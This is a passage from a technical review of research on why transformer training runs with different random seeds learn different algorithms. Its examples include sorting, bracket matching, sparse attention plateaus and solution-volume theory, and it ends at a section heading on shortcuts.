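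The arithmetic models are tiny and learn one task. To look for the same split in language models without hundreds of full training runs, Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. In each model, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with new random values. Then they trained all of the model's weights, old and new, on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. They used 80 seeds for each mixture.

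The smaller model, with 0.5 billion weights, gave different results depending on the share of exam questions in the mixture:

- At 5%, most runs scored near 0%. This is worse than guessing, which would give 25%, and it happened because the models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format.
- At 10%, the runs split. One group stayed near 0%, and the other scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better.

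Adding exam questions therefore had much the same effect as adding layers did for addition. At first no run succeeded reliably, then some did, then all did. But the split at 10% mainly separates the runs that learned to give a valid answer from those that didn't. Some runs in the better group had also recovered part of the original model's knowledge, though the extra training was too limited to restore all of it.

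Here too, the runs still formed separate groups when scored by loss. For the 10% mixture, Zhao and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak, and the test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss showed groups that were not visible in accuracy, because runs that all scored near 0% still differed in how much probability they gave to the right answers. The loss on the training text had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so the split on exam questions was not visible there.

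When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, every run of the larger model (1.5 billion weights) scored around 25% or better. Its runs split into successes and failures as the smaller model's did, but at much lower shares of exam questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to size. However, they trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for two, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from longer training. It is also unclear how many runs of the larger model there were, because the main text gives 80 seeds per mixture while the appendix gives 20 for its results across mixtures.

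### Turning statements into questions

In the exam experiment, the failing runs had not learned the format, but in another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the failing runs learned a consistent but wrong rule. The model has to turn an English statement into a question by moving a verb to the front, so "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence gives this answer, and so does the correct English rule, which is to move the auxiliary of the main clause.

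Every question in the training data fits both rules. The test uses sentences for which the two rules give different questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A model scores 100% if it always follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it always follows the first-verb rule.

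The training data also contains statements that the model only has to copy, and these can push it towards one rule or the other. Sentences with a clause in the middle, like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, favour the grammatical rule, while those with the clause at the end favour the first-verb rule. Zhao and colleagues varied the proportions of the two types and trained with 80 random seeds for each mix.

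When a tenth of the copied sentences had a clause in the middle, the mean score rose from near 0% to about 80%, with some runs scoring 0% and others between 80% and 100%. Adding more of these sentences changed how many runs fell into each group but never eliminated the failures. Even when all the copied sentences favoured the grammatical rule, some runs still learned the other rule.

Unexpectedly, only the larger models split into successes and failures when 90% of the copied sentences favoured the grammatical rule. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The three-layer models all scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

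In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) introduced the method of varying the copied sentences, though the question task is older. They trained 50 seeds for each dataset, and all their models were perfect on new sentences of the training kind. They tested each model on the harder sentences every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes between consecutive tests. Runs whose accuracy had settled ended at either 0% or 100%. In most of the runs that ended in between, accuracy kept swinging as training went on.

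Qin and colleagues also found that all 50 seeds failed to learn the grammatical rule when the training data had no copied sentences with a clause in the middle. The seed mattered when the data gave some support to both rules, since training could then settle on either. This could plausibly explain the split in arithmetic too. If more than one procedure gives correct sums up to 35 digits, and only some of those procedures work at 40, chance could determine which one a run learns. Zhao and colleagues didn't identify the procedures inside their addition models, but procedures are easier to examine in small models that sort lists of numbers.

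### Randomising part of a model and training all of it

The Qwen2.5 experiment shows that new random weights near the output can determine whether a language model regains a skill, at least when it is trained on few examples of that skill. It can't show how often complete training runs would split, because all 80 copies of a model began with the same lower layers from one original training run. This leaves out any variation that arises while those layers form. The experiment may also exaggerate the role of chance, because it damages a working model and then retrains it on limited data.

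Evidence from complete training runs is mixed, and much of it comes from models that were too weak for a split to show. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten full runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds, except in two 410-million-weight runs whose loss had spiked during training. But on the harder benchmarks, models of every size did no better than guessing. Runs with similar accuracy also differed in many of their individual answers. Agreement between two runs of the same size was typically about 0.5, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers.

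Baherwani, Chen and colleagues tested narrower skills in the same family of models and found that larger models learn them on a larger share of seeds (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026).

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-weight models that differed only in their initial weights. Their final scores varied little, with a standard deviation below one point on eight of ten benchmark measures. The two exceptions were tests with only 100 and 164 questions, where a few answers can shift the score. On MMLU in its usual format, however, the models averaged 25.9%, barely above guessing. They had trained on 210 billion tokens. In the same paper, a 13-billion-weight model trained for longer, and its MMLU score jumped suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller models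 may have stopped training before the stage at which some runs would have succeeded and others failed.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) compares eight complete training runs of models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Some measures were fairly stable, including HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

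Runs of larger models may become more alike in their ordinary predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different runs gave to the next token. These became more similar early in training and then less similar. In larger models they later became more similar again, but in the smallest they never did. Agreement on ordinary text doesn't guarantee agreement on harder problems, however. The 80 copies of Qwen2.5 had similar losses on their training text but still split on the exam questions.

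## Different algorithms behind the same training accuracy

Many functions give the right answer to every problem in the training range but different answers beyond it, so the training data doesn't determine which of them a run will learn. This is called *underdetermination*. Similarly, x = 3, y = 7 and x = 8, y = 2 both solve the equation x + y = 10, and you need another equation to determine which is correct.

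In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from another fault, in which a model does best on the training data by learning the wrong rule. For example, photographs of skin may contain ink marks that doctors drew around lesions they judged cancerous, and a model can do best by using the marks. Every run would share that defect, whereas the defects caused by underspecification differ from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested for underspecification by training models with different seeds and comparing them on unusual data. They found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

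A task with brackets shows how two rules can fit the same data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Under a counting rule, a string is acceptable if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under a nesting rule, each closing bracket must also have a matching opening bracket before it. Every training string either satisfied both rules, like "(())", or broke both, like "(()". Only the test contained strings such as "())(", which satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule.

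All 270 models, which differed in size, settings and seed, reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings. On the test strings, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few one-layer models followed neither rule and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for the familiar kind of string, because half of the bad ones also begin with an opening bracket. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the models learned the shortcut early in training, and that later training suppressed it only on familiar kinds of string.

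More training data of the same kind wouldn't determine whether a model learns counting or nesting, since every string would fit both rules or neither, but a different kind of data can. In grammar experiments, Qin and colleagues found that models memorised sentence structures when the training data contained few of them and committed to a general rule when it contained many. At intermediate numbers, results varied between seeds. Ye, Fu and colleagues, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, prove a related result for a simplified transformer. With L layers, it can work out which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3ᴸ steps across. Whether it learns a general method for doing so depends on whether most of the training graphs are within that limit.

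### Two ways to sort sixteen numbers

Accuracy on harder problems shows that runs have learned different functions, but not how each run computes its answers. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal computations of transformers trained to sort. Each model receives sixteen different whole numbers in random order, followed by a separator, and must write them out from smallest to largest. Each number is a single token, so the model has no digits to compare and has to learn the order of the numbers from examples.

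The model has two layers, although one is enough to sort. Each layer has one attention head, which draws on earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes the result. The model has no positional encoding.

Training used a fresh batch of 4,096 lists at each of 60,000 steps, or about 250 million lists. There are about 10²⁵ ways to choose sixteen numbers from 1 to 256, so the models could hardly have reached perfect accuracy by memorising lists. But they could still fail on rare kinds of list without this showing in the measured accuracy, as can happen with long carry chains in addition.

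Gatmiry and colleagues kept the order of the training data fixed and changed only the initial weights. They then deleted the attention step of layer 2 from each trained model and retested the model on lists of sixteen. Some models still sorted every list, while the others sorted almost none. Deleting the attention step of layer 1 made every model fail. The researchers call models that don't need layer 2's attention *single-stage* and those that do *two-stage*.

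Before the deletion, both kinds of model sort sixteen numbers perfectly. On longer lists, the single-stage models get worse, while the two-stage models stay almost perfect up to the longest possible list, which contains every number in the range. Accuracy here is measured per token, which is more lenient than exact match.

### Why longer lists are harder

When the range of numbers stays the same, longer lists are more crowded. With numbers from 1 to 20, a sorted list of four might be 3, 8, 12, 17, with gaps of 5, 4 and 5. A sorted list of ten might be 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 11, 12, 15, 18, 20, where no gap is larger than 3. A model sorting the short list has to choose 12 over 17 after writing 8, while a model sorting the long one has to choose 11 over 12 after writing 9.

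For K numbers drawn from 1 to N, the mean gap between sorted neighbours is (N + 1)/(K + 1). The chance that a given gap is exactly 1 is K/N. With N = 256, this gives:

| Numbers in the list | Mean gap | Chance that a given gap is 1 | Chance that three given gaps in a row are all 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.02% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 12% |
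| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

A training list of sixteen numbers contains about one gap of 1 on average, but several such gaps in a row are very rare, and the single-stage models can't handle them. Gatmiry and colleagues gave models short, scrambled lists of consecutive numbers, no longer than the lists in training. The two-stage models sorted them, while the single-stage models failed.

The reason seems to be how a single-stage model finds the next number. Its attention usually falls most heavily on the correct one, but some goes to slightly larger numbers, and the rest of the model has to pick the answer from this mixture. As lists get longer, the attention spreads over more numbers. In layer 1 of a single-stage model, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the attention at the training length, compared with 8.7 in lists eight times as long. In layer 1 of a two-stage model, the figures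 are about 1.5 and 3.1.

Training on longer lists changes which lists the models get wrong. Single-stage models trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of tokens right on 32 consecutive numbers, a list that random sampling would produce about once in 10³⁹ draws. Those trained on lists of 64, where small gaps between numbers are common and large ones are rarer, handled consecutive numbers perfectly. But every model failed abruptly on gaps above some size, and that size shrank as the training lists grew longer.

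A self-improvement loop would change the lists much more gradually. Going from 16 numbers to 17 lowers the mean gap only from 15.1 to 14.3, so even a single-stage model might label the first round well. Its weakness would matter more as the lists became crowded, unless training on slightly denser lists corrected it. Gatmiry and colleagues trained each model on a single length and didn't run a loop, so their results don't show whether this correction would happen.

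### How the two layers share the work

In a two-stage model, layer 1 mostly handles small gaps to the next number and layer 2 handles larger ones. As the gap grows, layer 1 attends more to the separator and to numbers already written, which can't be the answer. Without layer 2's attention, most two-stage models still chose the right token wherever the gap was 1, but they almost never sorted a whole list. A minority failed even at gaps of 1.

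Gatmiry and colleagues also forced one layer's attention onto a wrong number from the list and counted how often the model then wrote that number. For layer 1, they changed only the path that bypasses layer 2. This often changed the answer at a gap of 1 but had almost no effect at a gap of 20. Redirecting layer 2 nearly always changed the answer at larger gaps. At a gap of 1, the results for both layers varied a lot between runs.

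At the gaps typical of training lists, the layers seem to work one after the other. Layer 1 attends most to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and layer 2 about 99.5% of the time. The proposed explanation is that layer 1 finds a number somewhat above the current one, and layer 2 uses it as an upper limit for its search. In the list of ten above, suppose the model has just written 9 and layer 1 attends to 12. Layer 2 then only has to search between 9 and 12, where it finds 11.

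The hint appears in the score that layer 2 gives to each candidate number t:

s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x)ᵀ k(t, y)

Here z is the current number and t is the candidate. Layer 1 attends to x from the current position and to y from the candidate's position. The vector q depends on z and x, the vector k depends on t and y, and a larger product of q and k means more attention to t. Changing y made almost no difference, but changing x moved the region of high scores, which lay between z and x.

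In a further test, the experimenters set the current number to 250 and varied x. The number that layer 2 attended to most usually lay between 250 and x, and it rose with x until it levelled off at around 300. This pattern did not hold when x was very close to 250, so the hint alone can't explain why two-stage models sort the most crowded lists. On those lists, the models seem to depend more on layer 1's accuracy at small gaps.

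Results from models trained on shorter lists support this account. When the training lists had fewer than sixteen numbers, two-stage models varied in how far they generalised, and none generalised perfectly. Among two-stage models trained on lists of only four numbers, accuracy on 256-number lists correlated positively (0.77) with how much layer 1 attended to the list at gaps of 1.

### Steering with the initial weights

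The *initialisation scale* is the standard deviation of the random initial weights. Changing this scale in one layer was enough to decide which algorithm the models learned. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 100 seeds in each condition on lists of sixteen numbers from 1 to 128:

| Scale in layer 1 | Scale in layer 2 | Two-stage models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

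Even with a result of 100 out of 100, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%, but the effect is far too large to be chance. The suggested explanation is that larger initial weights produce larger gradients, so the layer that has them develops useful structure sooner. If layer 1 learns to sort before layer 2 becomes involved, layer 2 should then change little during training.

Theory gives this only indirect support. *Get rich quick (2024)* derives exact solutions for a simplified network and shows that the balance of initialisation scales and learning rates between layers controls how strongly the network learns features from its data. In its nonlinear networks, faster learning in the earlier layers could speed up feature learning. But the sorting models generalised to longer lists only when the later layer had the head start.

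Steering has a small drawback. When layer 2's scale was too large, some two-stage models relied too heavily on that layer, shared less of the work between layers and generalised less well. Changing both scales together was less useful. About half of the runs were two-stage with very small scales, and almost none were with very large ones. At intermediate scales, the share of two-stage runs varied without a clear pattern.

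The range of numbers and the width of the model also affected how likely a run was to be two-stage. Almost every run was single-stage when the numbers went up to 64, and most were two-stage when they went up to 512. With numbers up to 256, every run was two-stage when each token's vector had 32 components, and none was when it had 80. The odds were even at about 61 components. Gatmiry and colleagues infer that models learn to use layer 2 when the task is hard for their capacity. Neighbouring numbers are harder to tell apart with a single attention step when the range is larger, and easier when the vectors are wider.

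Widening these models therefore made them less likely to sort longer lists. Over part of the range of widths, Zhao and colleagues' four-layer counting models also became less likely to succeed as they grew wider. A switch between algorithms could explain that too, though nobody has shown that it does.

### Finding the minimum and giving change

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer model on a closely related task, finding the smallest of sixteen numbers from 1 to 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. They chose an initialisation scale that produced both kinds of model at similar rates. The single-stage models were more accurate on longer lists.

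Each kind has its own weakness. Two-stage models have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which becomes more common as lists grow. Single-stage models handle such lists better but have more trouble with repeated numbers. A possible reason is that copies of a wrong number add up. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of a₁ and each of n copies of the next number has a score of a₂. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so the minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

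a₁ − a₂ > log n

With ten copies, the difference must exceed 2.3, and with a hundred, 4.6. A second attention step may help make this distinction, but resistance to crowding mattered more on longer lists in this experiment.

In the third task, the model gives change by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 4, 9 and 20 and an amount of 34, it must write the remainders 14, 5, 1 and 0. At each step it must find the largest coin no greater than the remainder, much as sorting requires finding the next larger number. Models were trained with eight coins and then tested on larger sets. As in sorting, models that depended more on layer 2 tended to generalise better, but the link was weaker, and deleting layer 2's attention produced a broad spread of accuracies instead of two tight groups.

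An experimenter therefore can't assume that a solution using both layers will generalise better or worse. On each task, this depends on which inputs the solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common in longer problems.

### Does the simpler solution generalise better?

If training favours simple functions, underdetermination may do less harm than it seems to, since a general rule is often simpler than one with exceptions. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, make this argument precise with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. They propose that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, so a model should work at every length if that program does. Sorting takes one line of RASP-L, and their models sorted lists of 50 items well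 when the longest lists in training had at least 35.

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025)* proves that an idealised learner, which always returns the simplest function that fits its training data, generalises to every length once the training inputs are long enough. If the true rule is a machine with c internal states, inputs up to length 2c − 2 are sufficient. For example, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones takes two states, so strings of up to two characters are enough. With shorter inputs, different functions can fit all the data and still disagree on other inputs. Even then, this learner would return the same function for every seed, so it can't describe training in which different seeds produce different algorithms.

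Later theory concerns which tasks transformers can generalise on and how much data they need. For example, a short program can check whether a string with at most k a's has an even number of them, yet transformers fail to generalise on this task even at k = 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. Their bound on the number of training strings needed for this task grows exponentially with k. This helps explain why a task is hard for every run, but not why two runs on the same data differ.

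The sorting results are evidence against a cruder version of the simplicity argument, in which the solution with fewer working parts generalises better. They are weaker evidence against the RASP-L version. A single-stage model uses one attention step, but it can't be running the one-line sorting program exactly, because it fails on consecutive numbers. Its method may use few layers but still be complicated in other ways.

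Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also require training data varied enough that no shorter but wrong program fits it. Their counting models didn't generalise at all when every training example had the same length. The sorting models were trained on a single length, which may have allowed more wrong solutions to fit the data. But the two-stage models generalised from the same data, so lack of variety can't be the only cause.

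Other evidence suggests that training favours simple solutions. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) found that the attention heads in one-layer sorting models settled into simple arrangements, such as each handling its own part of the number range, both with and without weight decay. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reports that the features a learner with a simplicity bias picks up depend on how much training data it has. In the bracket experiment, which solution counted as simple also seemed to depend on the model, since weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting.

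### Beyond one attention head

Single-stage models fail to sort longer lists only when they have one attention head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, even the single-stage models sorted longer lists, as did models with only one layer. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so the second can't receive a hint from the first, and these models must be succeeding in some other way. Most transformers have several heads per layer and may avoid this failure.

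The split can also occur in deeper models, depending on how they are initialised. With four layers and one head in each, all 50 runs used at least two layers when every layer had the same initialisation scale. Halving the scale in layers 2 to 4 produced 14 models that needed only layer 1's attention. These models failed on longer lists, while all the models that used more than one layer succeeded.

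Leaving out positional encodings also limits how far the results apply. Gatmiry and colleagues say that models which encode absolute position can't generalise to longer inputs, and that adding position information made the learned algorithms harder to interpret. The first claim is too strong, since Zhou, Bradley and colleagues got good results on longer lists with learned absolute positions by shifting the training examples along the input so that every position was trained. It is still unclear how often models with positional encodings split into the same two kinds.

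Larger models can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They mostly used the 160-million-weight version of Pythia, an openly available model. In some runs, the model learned to combine neighbouring rearrangements into longer and longer blocks. In others, it learned to first work out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible final orders, and then identify the correct order among the rest. The first method usually generalised better to longer sequences.

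The order of the training data alone sometimes changed which method a run learned. Model size had little effect across the several sizes tested. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text tended to combine blocks, while those starting from random weights tended to use the even-or-odd shortcut. Li, Guo and Andreas could make the pretrained models favour the shortcut by training them to predict even or odd before the main task.

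Two computations that look different inside a model may still be versions of one algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023)* describes two methods networks use to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and finds that the method depends on the network's width and attention strength. *On the geometry and topology of representations (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025)* proposes that both methods carry out the same geometric calculation through different intermediate steps. The evidence that the sorting models learn two different algorithms is stronger, because the two kinds of model also give different answers on longer lists.

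### Recognising the algorithm on easy problems

Deleting layer 2's attention distinguishes the two kinds of sorting model, and this test needs only lists of the training length. In some bracket models, an attention head separated the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Models that showed this pattern on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Similar tests might help to choose the starting model for a self-improvement loop, where no one has answers to the harder problems.

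Deletion tests can mislead, though. When Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made every head in the bracket models attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. The effect on the test strings was much larger, and the two effects were only weakly related. For one common type of head, removing the attention pattern even made models better at applying the nesting rule, so the pattern was a sign of the rule but not how the models carried it out.

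Using either sign also requires knowing which algorithm generalises. In both experiments, the researchers learned this by testing many models on harder problems with known answers. The conclusion reversed between sorting and minimum-finding, so applying it to a new task without such a test would be risky.

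## Why some runs find the needed attention pattern and others do not

In the sorting models, runs that handled longer lists differed from runs that failed on them in where each layer attended. Many tasks, including reverse addition, need a *sparse* attention pattern, in which each output token draws on only a few earlier tokens. Training often makes no visible progress until the model learns to attend to the right tokens, and then accuracy jumps. The timing of the jump depends on the seed, and some runs end before it happens.

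### Why learning stalls

Suppose a model reads 16 random bits and must say whether three particular bits contain an odd number of 1s. There are 560 ways to choose three positions out of 16. A model that has found two of the three still can't do better than guessing, because the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss therefore gives almost no sign that the model is close.

Learning can also stall when partly correct attention does help. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) analyses a simple model that receives T random vectors of d numbers each and must attend to the last one and apply a fixed linear transformation to it. An untrained model spreads its attention evenly, so the last vector gets a share of 1/T, or 0.2% when T is 512.

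Two quantities describe the model's progress. One, w, measures how well it has learned the transformation. The other, a, is the last vector's attention score minus the score of the others. Both start at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

dw/dt ≈ (1 + a) / (T√d)

da/dt ≈ w / (T√d)

At first only w grows, because attending to the last vector brings no benefit until the model can use it. As w grows, attention moves towards the last vector, which speeds up the learning of w. This feedback ends the plateau abruptly. In simulations, the length of the plateau was almost exactly proportional to T√d. The plateau also grew with T and d in an ordinary two-layer transformer, though at different rates.

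The seed does not affect this calculation because w and a always start at zero. In a real network, random initial weights would give each run a slightly different start. Adding the two equations shows that 1 + w + a grows exponentially, at a rate of 1/(T√d). A run with a small head start would therefore leave the plateau earlier, by a time proportional to T√d. If real networks behave the same way, the same small difference between seeds should produce a larger difference in timing on longer sequences.

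Attention can improve gradually while the loss stays flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list of 16. The share of attention on the correct positions rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of this rise came before the loss dropped. During the plateau, the model got only the easiest part of the answer right and tended to repeat one token elsewhere. Models learning to add numbers of up to four digits also began with a partial solution, getting only the final carry right.

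### Ten seeds of Pythia

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same jumps in language models, using the Pythia runs assembled by van der Wal and colleagues, ten at each model size. They attribute the differences between runs to the initial weights, but each seed also changes the order of the training text and how it is divided into sequences, so either the weights or the data could be responsible.

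In Baherwani and colleagues' main test, the model reads a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. They counted a run as successful if the model gave the correct token the highest probability at the end of training. They then searched the run's saved checkpoints for the first one where this happened.

Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did. Runs of the same size learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

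These success rates come from a single string. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several strings on the 410-million-weight models, only seven of the ten runs could complete all of them. The jump also came at different times for different strings. The researchers suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one point in training and when to copy at another.

To test whether attention caused the jump, researchers compared the last checkpoint before it with the first one after it. They ran both checkpoints on the same text, replacing the attention pattern of one head at a time in the earlier checkpoint with that head's pattern from the later one. They then selected the 16 heads whose replacement most increased the probability of the correct token, excluding heads that merely shifted attention to the first token. Replacing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the later checkpoint's ability.

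One of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token, and another to the token the model needed to copy. Before the jump, both had spread their attention roughly evenly. The same procedure worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

This is stronger evidence than a jump in attention that coincides with a jump in accuracy, because the experimenters changed only where the heads attended and left the weights alone. But the new patterns direct the model to the answer's location, and the experimenters chose the heads for their effect on that answer. The two checkpoints were also at most 1,000 training steps apart, so the rest of the earlier model may have been almost ready. The experiment doesn't show that a run that never learned to copy would succeed with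 attention patterns from a run that did.

### Supplying the correct pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that do. In the *linear map* task, the model reads 16 random bits and must write 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if a particular three of the original bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise:

y = Ax mod 2

Here x holds the original bits, y holds the new ones, and A is a 16-by-16 table of zeros and ones with three ones in each row. The table stays the same throughout a run, so the model has to learn which three positions matter for each new bit.

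A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the table one row at a time, and the loss on each new bit dropped abruptly. During one drop, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention nearly evenly to focusing on the correct positions for a single row. Runs with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

The experimenters then added a multiple of A to the attention scores of every head. This directed the model to the correct positions without specifying how to use the bits there. Learning became smooth and almost immediate. In a harder version with eight ones in each row, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this help, but finished learning in under 1,000 steps with it.

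Gopalani and Hu, who introduced this kind of intervention, found that multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten shortened the plateau, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. Training was also much faster when the model started with the embeddings and attention weights of a fully trained model. Starting with a fully trained feed-forward network gave no such benefit.

Even a simple attention pattern becomes hard to find in a long sequence. In another of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the experimenters supplied the pattern, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

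Models with more attention heads generally learned both tasks better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head learns separately, so extra heads give a run more chances to find the needed pattern. This would help explain why larger models succeed on more seeds. Extra layers helped less reliably. On the linear map task, models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn in 10,000 steps, although one layer is enough to solve it.

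In these tasks, then, learning stalls until the run finds the attention pattern. But the addition and sorting runs that failed on longer problems, unlike runs stuck on a plateau, had already mastered their training tasks. The attention patterns they had found worked at the training lengths but not beyond them.

### How many weight settings work at each length

One way to study this failure is to ask how precisely a model's weights must be set to solve a task at a given length. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, define the *normalised exact-solution volume* as

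V(n) = vol(Sₙ ∩ [−B, B]ᴰ) / (2B)ᴰ

D is the number of weights, B is a fixed limit on the size of each weight, and Sₙ is the set of weight settings that give the right answer on every input of length n. V(n) is therefore the chance of getting a setting in Sₙ when every weight is chosen uniformly at random between −B and B.

Their main theorem gives this volume for four tasks on strings of n bits. It covers transformers with one layer and one attention head, whose attention scores are multiplied by log n to keep attention focused in long inputs. Zhu and Chiang also trained models on three of the tasks, using strings of up to 51 bits and 20 seeds per task. The last column shows average accuracy on strings of 511 bits, where guessing would give 50%:

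| Task | Required answer | V(n) | Accuracy at 511 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | the first bit | Θ(1) | 100% |
| Majority | whether more than half the bits are 1 | Θ(1/(n log n)) | 82.6% |
| Index | the bit at a requested position | Θ(1/n³) | 59.6% |
| Parity | whether the number of ones is odd | 0 for n > h + 1 | not trained |

Θ(1/n³), for example, means that V(n) stays between two fixed multiples of 1/n³ when n is large. In the last row, h is the width of the feed-forward network. The models for First and Index receive each token's position, while those for Majority and Parity do not. In these three experiments, the faster the volume shrinks, the worse the models do on long strings.

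The Index task shows why the volume shrinks. To retrieve the bit at position k, the model's attention score must be highest at k, and this must hold for every k up to n. The score at position k + Δ exceeds the score at k by

Δ(2χk² + ℓk + φ) + Δ²(χk + δ)

where χ, ℓ, φ and δ are combinations of the model's weights. This difference has to be negative for every other position. Ideally, the first bracket is zero and the second is negative. But the first bracket multiplies any error in χ by k², so an error that does no harm at position 10 has 100 times the effect at position 100. For inputs of length n, χ must be within about 1/n² of zero and ℓ within about 1/n. Multiplying these two widths gives 1/n³.

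This is one way runs can be equally accurate in training but differ on longer inputs. Going from 51 bits to 511 requires χ to be about 100 times closer to zero and ℓ about ten times closer, but the training data doesn't require this precision. Zhu and Chiang checked the prediction in 100 trained Index models, with 20 seeds at each of five maximum training lengths. Models with smaller χ and ℓ tended to be more accurate on unseen lengths, with rank correlations between coefficient size and accuracy of −0.655 for χ and −0.516 for ℓ.

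They then changed the architecture to stop the k² term from growing. The volume for Index improved to Θ(1/n), and average accuracy at 511 bits rose to 85.1%. The confidence intervals for the averages imply that the standard deviation between seeds also rose, from about 2 percentage points in the original runs, which were nearly all poor, to about 11.

The volume V(n) may also explain why a small increase in input length can be much safer than a large one. If V(n) followed 1/n³ exactly, it would shrink by 17% between lengths 16 and 17, but by 87.5% between 16 and 32. The theorem gives only the rate for long inputs, so these percentages are illustrations, not predictions for a particular model.

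Zhu and Chiang warn that differences in volume may not translate exactly into differences in accuracy, because real training doesn't sample weights uniformly. Initialisation and optimisation can both favour particular regions. In their Index experiments, for example, the weights applied to the squared position started with a standard deviation of only 0.1/N², where N is the longest training length, so every run began in a tiny part of the range that the theorem covers.

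One of their results also goes against the general pattern. Giving the Majority model a periodic positional encoding made its volume shrink faster, as 1/(n³ log n), but its average accuracy at 511 bits was 87.5%, no worse than without the encoding.

The volume depends on the architecture as well as the task. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that the weight settings for First and for Parity both have zero volume once inputs are long enough, in transformers with layer normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. In their model, random weights almost always produce a function that has some inputs where no single-bit change alters the answer. First and Parity have no such inputs. First keeps a constant volume in Zhu and Chiang's model, which leaves out layer normalisation and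 scales attention by log n. Zhu and Chiang also accept any correct answer, while Kövér and colleagues require a minimum level of confidence.

### Shortcuts and varied training data

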